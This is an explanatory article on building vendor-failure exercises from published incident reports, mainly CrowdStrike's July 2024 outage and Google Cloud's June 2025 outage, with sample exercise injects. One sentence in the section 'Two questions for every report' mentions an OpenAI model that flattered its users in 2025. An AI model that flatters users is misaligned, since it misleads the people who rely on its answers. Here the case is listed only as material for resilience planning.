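# Vendor post-incident reports as source material for failure exercises

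## What post-incident reports and failure exercises are

A post-incident report is a technology vendor's published account of a failure in its own service. It usually covers what broke, when and why, and what the vendor will change. Vendors call these accounts preliminary reviews, root cause analyses, postmortems or incident reports, but the name doesn't reliably indicate how detailed the report is.

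An exercise is a rehearsal in which staff respond to an invented failure. Emergency services rehearse for floods and explosions this way. A company that runs its claims desk or payroll on a vendor's cloud or AI model has a similar reason to rehearse, since it can neither see nor repair a fault in the vendor's systems. Its staff can notice the effects, decide what to do, switch to another way of working and tell people. The person who writes the exercise (the designer) needs a failure with believable details, and most of the public details are in vendors' own reports. But vendors write these reports for other purposes and at different times after the event.

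### The documents a failure produces

During a failure, the vendor posts status notices, which are short messages on a public web page that shows which of its services are working. Staff on the incident, or colleagues beside them, write the notices for all customers at once. The first often appears within an hour of the vendor noticing the problem, though the vendor may not notice until well after the first customer is affected. Updates follow until the service recovers. The writers may not know the cause yet, so a typical notice names a service and a symptom and perhaps gives a time for the next update.

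A preliminary review may follow days later. Engineers supply the content, and lawyers and press officers normally influence the wording, because journalists and investors will read it as well as customers who want to know whether it is safe to keep using the product. The full report can take weeks. It explains the failure and the promised repairs in more detail, for customers' engineers, risk managers and auditors. CrowdStrike, for instance, published its preliminary review five days after its July 2024 outage and its root cause analysis thirteen days after the review. Vendors follow different timetables, and some publish only once. Large customers sometimes also receive a private account, but this doesn't help exercise designers who have only the public reports.

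The dates on these documents matter as much as their contents to an exercise designer. A full report describes the first hour of a failure using knowledge that nobody had at the time. If the designer puts the report's explanation at the start of a scenario, the players won't face the confusion they are there to practise handling. Status notices are a better record of the information customers had, but they can miss a quiet degradation, in which a service keeps answering but its answers get worse. No alarm may sound at the vendor, and the status page can stay green for days or weeks.

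### Defect, trigger, rollout, rollback

Four ideas recur when vendors explain their failures, and an invented example can illustrate them. A vendor sells a program that writes referral letters for 2,000 clinics. In February, a programmer adds a routine that calculates how long each clinic is open by subtracting its opening time from its closing time. The routine gives a negative number for a clinic that closes after midnight, but no clinic does so yet. This is a latent defect, a fault that is present in a system but has no effect until something sets it off. At 09:05 on a Tuesday in June, a colleague publishes a new list of opening hours that includes a night clinic, open from 18:00 to 02:00. The routine calculates minus sixteen hours and the program crashes. The new list is the trigger, the change or event that sets off a latent defect.

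The number of clinics that lose their letters depends on how the vendor releases the list. If it reaches all 2,000 clinics at 09:05, they all lose their letters then. In a staged rollout, the vendor would send it to twenty clinics first, watch for an hour, and widen the release only if nothing went wrong, so only those twenty would lose their letters. Either way, the quickest fix is a rollback, a return to the version that ran before the change, which here means Monday's list. Letters then work again, but the February routine is still wrong and will crash on the next night clinic unless somebody repairs it.

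These distinctions help readers judge a vendor's promises. A vendor that promises to check its lists more carefully is addressing the trigger, while one that fixes the routine is addressing the defect but may still release its next change to every customer at once. Staged rollout can also mislead the customers who receive a change first. A clinic among the twenty will call its neighbours, hear that their letters are fine, and conclude that the fault is its own.

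### Tabletop and functional exercises

The vocabulary of exercises comes from emergency management, and in the United States largely from *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020). The Federal Emergency Management Agency revised that text in 2025. The programme is still in use; in June 2026 the government asked for public comment on its documentation, in the Federal Register's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026).

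A tabletop exercise is a discussion in which a facilitator presents a scenario set at a simulated time and the players talk through what they would do, without being blamed for wrong answers. *Situation Manual* (2020), a template on the website of Missouri's emergency management agency, follows the usual format. Each module opens with an update on events, the players discuss it in groups organized by function, and a spokesperson from each group reports to everyone.

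In a functional exercise, staff carry out their real tasks in real time, although they usually only simulate moving people and equipment. Controllers feed events to the players. Evaluators watch the players and compare their actions with the organisation's plans. A simulation cell, which may be one person with a telephone and an email account, plays everyone who is not taking part, such as the vendor, a regulator or an angry customer.

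HSEEP recommends discussion-based exercises for organisations that want to review a plan, and operational exercises for those that want to know whether their people can carry it out. For vendor failures, a tabletop will show whether the people in the room agree on who may switch a vendor's service off, but it cannot show whether the manual process they would fall back on still works. It is also weak on detection, because noticing that a model's answers have got worse is the players' hardest task, and a facilitator who announces the change has done it for them. A functional exercise can mix the bad answers into ordinary work to test whether players notice them.

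### One inject, field by field

An inject is a scripted event or piece of information that exercise staff give to players at a set moment. The master scenario events list (events list) is the timed table of all injects. Under HSEEP, it also includes the actions expected of players and contingency injects, which controllers hold in reserve in case players don't take those actions. HSEEP provides for an events list only in operational exercises, but a tabletop facilitator can use one too, and it is worth the trouble for vendor failures because timing matters so much in them.

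Each entry has ten fields. The table shows them filled in for a functional exercise at a company that owns some of the clinics, on the morning of the opening-hours failure.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event number | 4 |
| Designated scenario time | Tuesday, 09:40 |
| Event type | Inject |
| Inject mode | Email |
| From | The vendor's status page, played by the simulation cell |
| To | Duty IT manager |
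| Message | "EXERCISE ONLY. We are investigating reports that some customers cannot create letters. Next update at 10:40." |
| Expected participant response | Rings at least two clinics to ask whether letters work; decides whether to move to paper; tells every clinic |
| Exercise objective | Within 15 minutes of the vendor's first notice, the duty IT manager decides whether clinics switch to paper letters and informs them, in line with the continuity plan |
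| Notes | Record the time of the decision. If there is none by 10:00, release contingency inject 4a: a receptionist calls about a patient who is waiting for an urgent referral. Do not hint at the opening-hours list. |

The objective follows the form of HSEEP's example, in which city staff must issue a public alert within 15 minutes of learning of a hazardous material spill. An evaluator can mark it by timing the response. The notice is deliberately vague, so the duty manager cannot learn from it that by 09:40 the faulty list has been out for 35 minutes, or that "some customers" means all 2,000 of them.

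The exercise staff know what is really wrong in the scenario (the February routine, the new list, the minute at which the vendor will roll back). This is called the ground truth, and large exercises appoint an adviser to keep its details consistent. Players are probably not meant to see it, although HSEEP's table of documents gives its distribution as "All Participants" and the glossary counts players as participants. This looks like a slip, because the same doctrine keeps scenario information out of the plan that players receive, and working templates keep the ground truth from them. The *Controller and Evaluator (C/E) Handbook* from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) contains scenario information and therefore carries an instruction not to give it to players. The *Controller/Evaluator Handbook*, a template on the State of Oregon's website, has the ground truth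 in an appendix. Secrecy is essential in a vendor-failure exercise because most of the players' job is to work out what has happened from very little information.

### Why designers turn to real incidents

A scenario should be plausible, realistic and challenging, according to HSEEP, and the times in the events list should be based on advice from subject experts. An exercise designer working for a customer rarely has access to an expert on the vendor's internal systems. A post-incident report is the nearest substitute, because the vendor's engineers have already worked out what failed, in what order, and sometimes how long they took to notice. Players also often object that a big vendor would never release a change to everyone at once, which is hard to sustain when the vendor has admitted doing so.

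An exercise that copies an incident whole rehearses a failure the vendor has since fixed. Designers can largely avoid this problem by keeping the incident's pattern, such as a hidden fault and a slow first notice, and changing the part that breaks.

British financial rules are a good place to look for an official recommendation of the practice, because they require firms to test themselves against disruption. Since March 2022, banks, insurers and some other firms have had to set an impact tolerance for each important service, meaning the most disruption they could tolerate, including a time limit. They then test whether they can stay within it in "severe but plausible" scenarios. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) wrote the rules, and the two regulators differ on past incidents.

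The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Operational resilience impact tolerances for important business services* (SS1/21) says in paragraph 6.2 that firms "could consider previous incidents or near misses" when they set scenarios. These can come from the firm itself, the rest of the financial sector, or "other sectors and jurisdictions". Paragraph 6.13 applies the same idea to suppliers. A firm may choose a scenario in which a third party or its supply chain fails, again based on earlier incidents anywhere. Firms "should" identify their scenarios, but they only "could" draw on past incidents, so a London insurer may base a test on an American software company's outage but doesn't have to.

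The FCA's *SYSC 15A.5 Scenario testing* makes no such suggestion. Firms must cover adverse circumstances "of varying nature, severity and duration", and the guidance lists five kinds of scenario to consider, including the loss of critical third-party services and the corruption of critical data. It mentions past events only in requiring firms to hold a lessons-learned exercise after a test or a disruption of their operations. The FCA expects firms to work with their suppliers to make the tests valid, but firms remain responsible for the result. A small customer of a very large AI vendor may struggle to arrange this, and would then have to rely on the published reports.

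Under the PRA's text, firms can also make a scenario harder by removing more resources or lengthening the outage, so an exercise based on a past incident need not simply repeat it. The PRA also treats a service that keeps running with insufficient integrity as outside its impact tolerance. On that reading, an AI model that promptly returns wrong answers can put a firm in breach just as an outage can, so the testing plan should include declines in output quality that occur without an outage.

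### Exercises on AI failure so far

The AI exercises of the past two years have mostly concerned attack and misuse. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three tabletops in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, fifteen to twenty senior officials played Cabinet members while criminals in the scenario used FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The harm came from misuse rather than a faulty update by the model's makers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* covers a crisis simulation in Washington on 8 April 2025. Participants began with research on several AI risks, including system failures, but the theme was national security and the future of conflict. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence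 Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* covers two earlier US tabletops on security incidents.

The *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) from In-Q-Tel, a US investment organisation that works with the intelligence agencies, includes some coverage of ordinary malfunction. It distinguishes intentional AI failures from unintentional ones such as data drift, in which the data a model receives becomes different from the data it was trained on. It also advertises a 60-minute role-play about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting.

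Finance has come closest to rehearsing an AI vendor's failure, though its exercise involved a cloud vendor. *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that the Cross-Market Operational Resilience Group ran an industry-wide simulation of disruption to a global cloud provider in October 2026. The Bank of England will add a scenario on advanced AI to its 2027 stress test, with a focus on sophisticated cyber incidents. *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm* (Sellers, 2026) reports that finance ministers approved tabletop drills, which also focus on cyberattacks. A designer who wants to rehearse a bad model update with no attacker has few ready-made scenarios to borrow and will have to start from what vendors have published.

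### Two questions for every report

The designer works out what a customer could have known at each moment by comparing the vendor's timeline with the status notices and with what customers could see for themselves. This determines the earliest time an inject can arrive and how much it can reveal.

The other question is what the vendor left out. The clinics' vendor might publish every line of the faulty routine but not how long callers waited for its helpline, which a duty manager would most want to know. The designer then has to fill the gap with a labelled assumption, which is an invented detail, marked as invented and given as a range instead of a single figure, such as a wait of 20 to 90 minutes. Both questions apply equally to the outages at CrowdStrike in 2024 and Google Cloud in 2025, the OpenAI model that flattered its users in 2025, and the two periods, in 2025 and 2026, when Anthropic's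 customers got worse answers than usual.

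## CrowdStrike, July 2024: a preliminary review and a root cause analysis that tell different stories

CrowdStrike sells a security product called Falcon, which includes a sensor that runs on every computer the customer wants to protect and watches for signs of an attack. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to sensors on Windows machines. The machines crashed, and many could not restart. Airlines grounded flights, hospitals cancelled operations and some emergency call centres stopped working, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *An Outage Strikes* (2025), the transcript of a hearing held two months later.

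CrowdStrike published its first full account, the *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), on 24 July and its second, the *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), on 6 August. The dates given in the two reports agree, but a customer who read only the review would have looked for the fault in the wrong place.

### Five months and 78 minutes

The fault existed for almost five months before it did any harm. On 28 February CrowdStrike released version 7.11 of the sensor, which added a feature for detecting attacks that abuse named pipes, a Windows mechanism that programs use to pass data to each other. CrowdStrike stress-tested the feature on 5 March and sent out the first data file for it the same day. Three more data files followed between 8 and 24 April, and all four worked normally.

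At 04:09 UTC on Friday 19 July, CrowdStrike released a new version of the same file, Channel File 291, and reverted the change 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Only Windows machines that had sensor 7.11 or newer and downloaded the file in those 78 minutes could crash. The release came just after midnight in New York and in the early afternoon in Sydney, so an office's losses depended partly on whether its computers were switched on.

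The bad file was available for 78 minutes, but a machine that picked it up could stay down for days.

### Twenty-one fields, twenty values

CrowdStrike changes what the sensor does by releasing new sensor code or by sending content, which is data files that tell the existing code what to look for. New code goes to CrowdStrike's own staff first, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers may stay one or two versions behind. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the company released ten to twelve content updates a day. Customers could not choose when to receive these updates.

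Code and content both use what CrowdStrike calls a template type, which its glossary for the incident described as a pre-made form (CrowdStrike, 2024). When a program creates a named pipe, the sensor fills in the form with facts about the event. For each field, the content gives the text that would make the event suspicious. The form, the code that fills it in and the content must therefore all use the same number of fields.

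The file that defined the named-pipe form listed 21 fields, but the sensor code supplied only 20 values. Testing missed the mismatch because the test content had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard accepts anything, so the sensor didn't need to read the missing value. The content CrowdStrike released in March and April never used the 21st field either.

The 19 July file contained two new sets of matching criteria, one of which required particular text in the 21st field. Before release, a program called the Content Validator checked both sets against the definition of the form, which allowed for 21 fields, and passed them. But the sensor held a list of only 20 memory addresses, one for each value. The next time Windows notified it of named-pipe activity, the sensor tried to check the 21st field by reading one place past the end of the list, an error called an out-of-bounds read. It treated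 what it found there as an address and tried to fetch text from it, which caused the crash because the address was invalid.

Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault stops the whole machine rather than just one application. That part also loads early when Windows starts, so a restarted computer could crash again before downloading the good file.

The latent defect was therefore in the February sensor code, and the July content triggered it. CrowdStrike rolled back that content at 05:27 but did not have a corrected sensor ready for all customers until August.

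### Content in July, sensor code in August

CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* (2024), published a day after the outage as the first technical explanation, attributed the crashes to a logic error triggered by the update and reported that the company had corrected it by changing the content. The review of 24 July gave a similar explanation. CrowdStrike wrote that one set of criteria contained "problematic content data" and had passed validation because of a bug in the validator. It added that "Sensor Content", its name for what ships with the sensor itself, had not triggered the event, and that the Content Interpreter, the part of the sensor that reads the files, was designed to handle bad content gracefully. A two-part cause was already hard to find in this account, and in a summary of the review CrowdStrike simply attributed the crashes to a defect in the content.

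In its August root cause analysis, CrowdStrike shifted its explanation to the sensor. The first two findings are that the sensor's code supplied 20 values where the definition had 21, and that the interpreter did not check that a value existed before trying to read it.

Most of the July statements are accurate when read closely. The sentence about Sensor Content is literally true, because new content did trigger the crashes. But CrowdStrike counts template types as Sensor Content, and the template type involved had the wrong number of values. A customer's engineer could easily have taken the sentence to mean that the sensor was not at fault at all.

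The remark about graceful handling describes an intention, and CrowdStrike conceded later in the same review that the interpreter could not handle this exception. The root cause analysis helps explain why by reproducing a crash report from an affected machine, which includes the debugging tool's standard warning that ordinary error-handling code cannot protect against this kind of fault. The interpreter lacked the check it needed before the read.

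The claim that the content was bad is harder to defend. The definition specified 21 fields and the content matched it, so by CrowdStrike's own specification the fault was in the sensor. When CrowdStrike repaired the sensor, it made the code supply 21 values and called this the correct number. With that repair, the July file should have had a 21st value to compare and should not have caused a crash. The analysis still lists a "logic error" in the validator, which is reasonable in that a validator should compare content with what the sensor actually supplies.

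The two documents give the same account of what happened. The main difference is that the review covers the trigger but leaves out the latent defect. They come close to contradicting each other only where the July review describes the content as defective.

CrowdStrike probably knew about the mismatch when it published the review on 24 July. According to the root cause analysis, on 19 July, the day of the outage, the company developed a patch that counts the fields of a template type. A day later it wrote that it understood how the issue had occurred, though not yet how the flaw had arisen. CrowdStrike did say in the review that it was using generalised terms and that a fuller analysis would follow, but nothing public shows why it left the mismatch for later.

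The omission mattered to customers deciding how urgently to install the August update. Every sensor from version 7.11 on still had the defect after CrowdStrike withdrew the file, and until the corrected version arrived, customers relied on a new validator rule that allowed only wildcards in the 21st field. A customer who blamed the content would wrongly conclude that withdrawing the file had ended the danger.

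The July version also persisted in later documents. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024), published with the root cause analysis, reversed the mismatch by stating that the sensor expected 20 fields and the update "provided 21", as if the content had been too long. The company's prepared testimony in September likewise mentioned an extra input. CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* (2024), posted the day after the root cause analysis, correctly described code trying to inspect a 21st value when it had only 20.

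Readers were also confused. Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage* placed the bug in a content update of 28 February, but CrowdStrike's release that day was a sensor. At the hearing, Representative Laurel Lee told Meyers that the root cause analysis had attributed the outage to the validator. Meyers did not correct her, and later told another member that it was an issue with the validator. An exercise can reproduce this confusion by giving players the first explanation early and the second much later, to see whether anyone revisits a decision based on the first.

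### Six findings and their dates

The analysis lists six findings, each with one or two fixes.

| Finding | Fix | Date given |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No check on the number of fields when CrowdStrike built the sensor | A check in the build tool | Developed 19 July, in use 27 July |
| 2. No bounds check in the interpreter | A bounds check; a sensor that supplies 21 values | Check added 25 July; both due for all sensors from 7.11 on by 9 August |
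| 3. Tests covered too few kinds of matching criteria | Automated tests with a non-wildcard in every field | Complete, undated |
| 4. A logic error in the validator | Only wildcards in field 21; new checks against what the sensor supplies | Wildcard rule complete, undated; new checks due 19 August |
| 5. Validation should include tests in the interpreter | Tests for every new set of criteria | Complete, undated |
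| 6. New content should have staged deployment | Release in successive rings of customers; more customer control over timing | Complete, undated |

The dates make some of these fixes easy to follow up. Mark Green, who chaired the full committee, asked whether there was now a specific test for non-wildcard criteria in the 21st field. CrowdStrike could have answered from finding 3. Instead, in written answers printed with the hearing, it quoted the passage on bounds checks under finding 2 and confirmed that it had implemented those checks.

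Finding 5 implies that before July CrowdStrike did not run each new set of criteria through a real interpreter. It had stress-tested the feature in March with one set of test content and afterwards relied on the validator. Meyers similarly told the committee that, under the old process, validators checked that each configuration conformed to a standard. Delta Air Lines later argued in court that a test on a single computer would have exposed the error, and the judge repeated this argument in a ruling covered by The Star's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). Delta's claim remains an allegation, but it is plausible given the account of the defect, in which the crash needed only an affected sensor and a named pipe.

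Finding 6 is oddly worded as a recommendation that each new set of criteria "should be deployed in a staged rollout". Neither document plainly states the underlying fact, that the July file had no staged rollout, although the review's promise of one strongly suggests it. In his first minutes of questioning, Green asked whether updates went global all at once. Meyers answered that CrowdStrike had distributed them to all customers "in one session" and had since changed this. He explained that CrowdStrike treated sensor releases as code and content as mere configuration, so content skipped the stages that code went through.

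Meyers said that under the new arrangement, CrowdStrike sends content to its own machines first. Customers can then put some computers in an early group, leave others on general release, and delay or refuse updates on the most sensitive ones. CrowdStrike cannot override these choices. Until a computer receives an update, its sensor lacks the newest information about threats.

### What the documents left out

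Most vendors leave some of the same gaps. Neither document gives the number of machines that crashed. The usual figure of 8.5 million Windows devices is Microsoft's estimate, and members of Congress used it at the hearing without objection from Meyers. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), a web page that collects the company's notices on the incident, gives percentages instead. It reports that, compared with before the update, more than 97% of Windows sensors were online on 24 July and about 99% on 29 July.

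These percentages cover all Windows sensors, including those that never crashed, so they are a poor measure of how far the repairs had got. If 10 of every 100 sensors had crashed and 97 were now online, 3 of those 10 would still be down, and the recovery rate among affected machines would be 70%. The share of sensors that crashed isn't public, so a designer who wants a recovery curve for a scenario has to invent one.

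CrowdStrike rolled back the file 78 minutes after releasing it, but has not published when it first noticed the crashes, whether its own monitoring or its customers raised the alarm, or how long it took to connect the crashes with the new file. Its first public notices referred to "reports of crashes", which may mean that customers raised the alarm. At the hearing, several members praised the speed of the response, but none asked exactly when it began. An exercise therefore has to assume a detection time and label it as an assumption. A fair range is 10 to 60 minutes after release, because it leaves at least some time for diagnosis and rollback.

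CrowdStrike did not identify who decided to release the file. Green asked whether a person or an AI had made the decision. Meyers replied that AI was not responsible and that the release was part of a standard process. Green then asked in writing how much CrowdStrike relied on AI or automation in its updates compared with manual decisions. CrowdStrike answered only that AI had not caused the incident. Representative Morgan Luttrell asked how many validators there were, and Meyers promised to get back to him, but the printed answers contain no number.

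As soon as the analysis came out, critics made the broader complaint that CrowdStrike had left out the organisational causes, according to The Stack, a technology news site. It quoted the software engineer Lorin Hochstein, who argued that understanding an incident means reconstructing what people knew when they made their decisions. Green also asked CrowdStrike about a press report in which almost two dozen former employees said the company valued speed over quality. CrowdStrike denied that a lack of quality control had caused the outage. When asked how many complaints about quality its staff had made in the past year, it gave no figure.

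The documents also omit the labour and money that customers spent on recovery. Meyers described some of the labour. At first somebody had to restart each machine by hand, delete the file and let Windows start again. CrowdStrike then produced a USB stick that removed the file automatically, and finally a method that didn't require anyone at the machine. Meyers told the committee that the automated methods arrived "within the next day or so" and accounted for the bulk of the recovery. His prepared statement dates them to 22 July, three days after the crash. That difference matters a great deal to a company with computers in remote offices, as does the distance someone has to travel to reach them. Meyers had offered to drive ten hours to help one customer.

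Representative Eric Swalwell cited an estimate by the insurance company Parametrix that the outage caused $5.4 billion in losses and affected a quarter of Fortune 500 companies. Paley (2024), in *CrowdStrike is feeling the heat*, reported Delta's claim that the outage led it to cancel 7,000 flights over five days and cost it more than $500 million.

### Lawsuits and outside reviews up to 2026

Delta sued CrowdStrike in Georgia on 25 October 2024. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* quotes one allegation, that CrowdStrike had released the update "without staged deployments", which Meyers had already more or less confirmed under oath. In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let Delta pursue claims of gross negligence and computer trespass and a narrowed fraud claim, but dismissed its other fraud claims. CrowdStrike's lawyer expected the contract to cap any damages in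 the single-digit millions of dollars, according to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*.

The ruling settled what Delta may try to prove but added no facts about the night of the outage. New facts are more likely to come from discovery, in which each side can demand the other's documents. CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note on its legal position from after August 2025, describes discovery as ongoing. Discovery could eventually produce a minute-by-minute account of the 78 minutes.

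The two sides also dispute how much of Delta's trouble was its own doing. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, CrowdStrike and Microsoft criticised the airline for how it handled the outage and for refusing offers of help. The US government ended its inquiry into the airline's difficulties in June 2026, as iTnews reported in *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*. The dispute is useful to an exercise designer because it suggests that the same faulty file can disrupt one customer for a morning and another for most of a week, depending on how each recovers.

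Insurance disputes have revealed more of the outage's costs. Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (July 2026) reported that United was suing one of its insurers over a $5 million share of its outage losses, after seven others had paid. The insurer replied that third parties had already compensated United in full, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*. CrowdStrike's August 2026 financial guidance still included an item for costs and recoveries from the "July 19 Incident".

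The outside reviews have added the least. CrowdStrike first posted the preliminary review at 03:35 UTC on 24 July without mentioning them, and added the promise to commission them at 22:17 the same day. By 6 August it had engaged two software security firms to examine the sensor code and had begun an independent review of its quality process. A day later it reported that two outside firms had examined claims that attackers could exploit the bug, and it concluded that they could not. This is the only result released. The hub's answers to common questions, last updated in October 2024, still described the wider work as ongoing, and CrowdStrike does not appear to have published the reviewers' names or findings since.

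### An inject: the file is withdrawn and the machines stay down

On the evening of 19 July, CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* (2024) announced that the company had identified and isolated the issue and deployed a fix. Further down, it explained that machines that kept crashing had to be started in a special Windows repair mode so that the faulty file could be found and deleted. Computers with encrypted disks might also need a recovery key. The statement was accurate, but a manager who read only the opening could have told the board that the outage was over.

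At first, even getting the instructions was a problem. Ullrich (2024) noted in *Widespread Windows Crashes Due to Crowdstrike Updates* that customers had to log in to CrowdStrike's support site to read its original advisory. Ullrich also passed on reports of phishing emails, and by 22 July criminals were circulating a fake recovery manual.

The inject below applies the pattern to the clinic company from the earlier example, which has three technicians and 140 computers across twelve clinics. The vendor in the inject sells backup software, because players would recognise a security product at once. CrowdStrike published repair steps but no repair times, so I assume 10 to 40 minutes per machine and label that figure as an assumption. With 96 computers down, three technicians would need about five to twenty-one hours, not counting travel.

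| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event number | 7 |
| Designated scenario time | Wednesday, 07:10 |
| Event type | Inject |
| Inject mode | Email |
| From | The backup vendor's support team, played by the simulation cell |
| To | Duty IT manager |
| Message | "EXERCISE ONLY. We have found the cause of the crashes on some Windows computers and withdrew the faulty file at 06:50. The fix is in place. Computers that are working need no action. If a computer keeps crashing, follow the repair steps in the customer portal. Encrypted computers may need a recovery key. This was not a cyberattack." |
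| Expected participant response | Asks clinics how many computers are still down before telling anyone that the problem is over; finds the recovery keys; decides which clinics the technicians visit first; tells affected clinics to open on paper |
| Exercise objective | Within 20 minutes of the vendor's notice, the duty IT manager tells every clinic whether to open on paper and when to expect a technician, in line with the continuity plan |
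| Notes | Ground truth: 96 of 140 computers are down and none will recover without a visit. Labelled assumption: each repair takes 10 to 40 minutes; the simulation cell picks a time from that range. If the manager asks for the recovery keys, reply that the list is on a server that has also crashed and that head office has a printed copy. If the manager announces that the outage is over, or has told the clinics nothing by 07:30, release contingency inject 7a: a receptionist calls to say that every screen is still blue and the first patients arrive at 08:00. |

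## Google Cloud, June 2025: live notices set against the final report

Many companies run their products on Google Cloud, which rents out computing power, databases and AI models. On 12 June 2025, requests to its services began to fail worldwide. Unlike CrowdStrike, Google disclosed how quickly it noticed the failure. It also posted fourteen notices during the outage, a short analysis that night and a full report the next afternoon, so an exercise designer can compare what Google's engineers knew with what its customers could read at the same moment.

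Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025), a page from a service that tracks other companies' status pages, has all sixteen posts. Copies like this are worth saving because by June 2026 the outage had dropped off the summary page of Google Cloud's *Service Health*. Google gave its times in US Pacific time, seven hours behind UTC, and it is easiest to convert every other company's log to Pacific time.

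### A staged rollout that tested nothing

A program called Service Control checks that each request to a Google Cloud service comes from a customer who is allowed to make it and is within their quota, a cap on usage. Each region (a group of data centres in one area) runs its own copy, which reads the rules from that region's own database.

On 29 May Google added code for extra quota checks to Service Control and released it one region at a time. The faulty part would run only after a certain kind of policy change, and none arrived during the rollout, so each region looked healthy and Google moved on to the next. Hochstein (2025), in *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up*, compared this to laying a land mine in every region without anyone stepping on one.

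At about 10:45 on 12 June, a policy change containing blank fields entered the database. It reached every region within seconds, as Google had designed quota policies to do. Service Control followed a null pointer (a reference to data that wasn't there), had no code to handle the error, and crashed. It then restarted, read the same blank fields and crashed again. As with CrowdStrike, new data triggered a latent defect in the code.

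Google had given the new check an off-switch, which it calls a red button, but not a feature flag. A feature flag keeps new code inactive until engineers turn it on, usually for a few internal projects first. Google wrote that with a flag it would have caught the fault in staging, the test environment. Hochstein asked how Google could know that, and the doubt seems fair, because turning on the code in staging would have exposed the fault only if somebody had also given it a policy with blank fields. A flag might still have limited the damage if Google had been only partway through turning the code on when the bad policy arrived.

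Congdon (2025), in *When Red Buttons Aren't Enough*, suspected that the team relied on the off-switch as its whole safety plan and expected it to work faster than it did. After finding the cause, the engineers took about 15 minutes to prepare the switch and up to another 15 to install it everywhere.

The off-switch caused a second problem in the largest regions, especially us-central1 in Iowa. Many copies of Service Control restarted at once and overloaded the database they all read from. Service Control lacked the usual protection, randomised exponential backoff, which spreads requests out by making each program wait a random time before trying again and roughly double the wait after each failure. Google had to slow the restarts by hand and send some of the traffic to other databases.

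### What Google knew and what it posted

| Pacific time | Inside Google | On Google's status page |
|---|---|---|
| 10:45 | The policy change goes out and the crashes begin | No notice |
| 10:47 | Engineers are assessing the problem | No notice |
| 10:55 | Engineers know the cause and start preparing the off-switch | No notice |
| 11:10 | The off-switch is ready | No notice |
| 11:25 | The off-switch is in place everywhere; smaller regions start to recover | No notice |
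| 11:46 | Recovery continues | Google is investigating; "Workaround: None at this time" |
| 12:09 | Recovery continues | Some locations have recovered |
| 12:30 | Recovery continues | All locations except us-central1 have "fully recovered" |
| 12:41 | Recovery continues | Google has identified the cause; customers still have trouble with individual products |
| 12:48 | All regions except us-central1 have recovered | No new notice |
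| 13:25 | Service Control recovers in us-central1 | No new notice |
| 14:00 | Products are catching up | Google sees signs of recovery in us-central1 |

Google gave most of the internal times as minutes from the start of the incident, so the clock times here are counted from 10:45. Elsewhere Google put the start at 10:49 or 10:51, which would make these times four or six minutes later.

When the first notice appeared at 11:46, the engineers had known the cause for about 50 minutes and had finished installing the off-switch about 20 minutes earlier. Customers read that the engineering team "continues to investigate". The line about workarounds was accurate, since customers could not repair the fault themselves. But a manager deciding whether to move staff to paper would have planned differently had they known that a repair was already in place.

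Google attributes the hour of silence to its status page, which depended on the cloud that had failed. Congdon wouldn't have been surprised if institutional caution had added to the delay, because somebody has to authorise a message that everything is down. Nobody outside Google can check whether it did. The broken status page cannot explain why Google took another 55 minutes after its first notice to write, at 12:41, that it had identified the cause, because Google posted three other notices in between.

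The 12:30 notice overstated the recovery. Eleven minutes later, Google explained that the "underlying dependency" had recovered outside us-central1, but that customers were still having trouble with individual products. Google was probably describing Service Control in the earlier notice, but customers would have thought it meant the products they paid for. The notice may have been early even for Service Control, because Google's analysis that night put the recovery of the other regions at 12:48.

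### Forty minutes, three hours or seven and a half

Google's documents support at least three answers to how long the outage lasted.

The shortest duration is 40 minutes, the time Google took to install the off-switch everywhere. It is a fair measure of how quickly the engineers repaired the fault, but recovery was only beginning then.

Google's short analysis listed the incident's duration as three hours, from 10:49 to 13:49. That period covers the main failure, in which Google's systems rejected customers' requests, and ends when the last region had recovered. Individual products could take longer to recover. Google Cloud's *Service Health* history for Spanner, the database that Service Control reads from, lists the same incident at 2 hours 54 minutes.

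The longest duration is 7 hours 27 minutes. CRN's *Google Cloud, Cloudflare Apologize For Massive Outage* gives the start and end times as 10:51 and 18:18. The end time is when the last product recovered. That product was Vertex AI Online Prediction, which runs AI models and returns their answers on request. A company that used Google only for storage might call this figure absurd, but it could be the right one for a company whose claims desk depended on a model hosted there.

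The forecasts for that product were also wrong, this time because they were too pessimistic. At 17:06 Google expected errors from some of its ready-made models to last until 22:00, and it repeated the forecast at 17:33. At 17:59 it reported that the errors had stopped at 17:05, a minute before the first forecast. Two regions, in Belgium and Singapore, were still short of capacity. Google expected to restore them by 19:45 and did so by 18:18. A customer who trusted the forecasts could have arranged an evening of unnecessary manual work.

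Google's short analysis lists more than 80 affected products but omits Vertex AI Online Prediction and Dataflow, a data-processing service, which were both among the last to recover. In the full report, Google wrote only that some products took longer to recover "depending upon their architecture". The live notices are the better source on Vertex AI Online Prediction, and an exercise designer who read only the later documents would miss the longest part of the outage.

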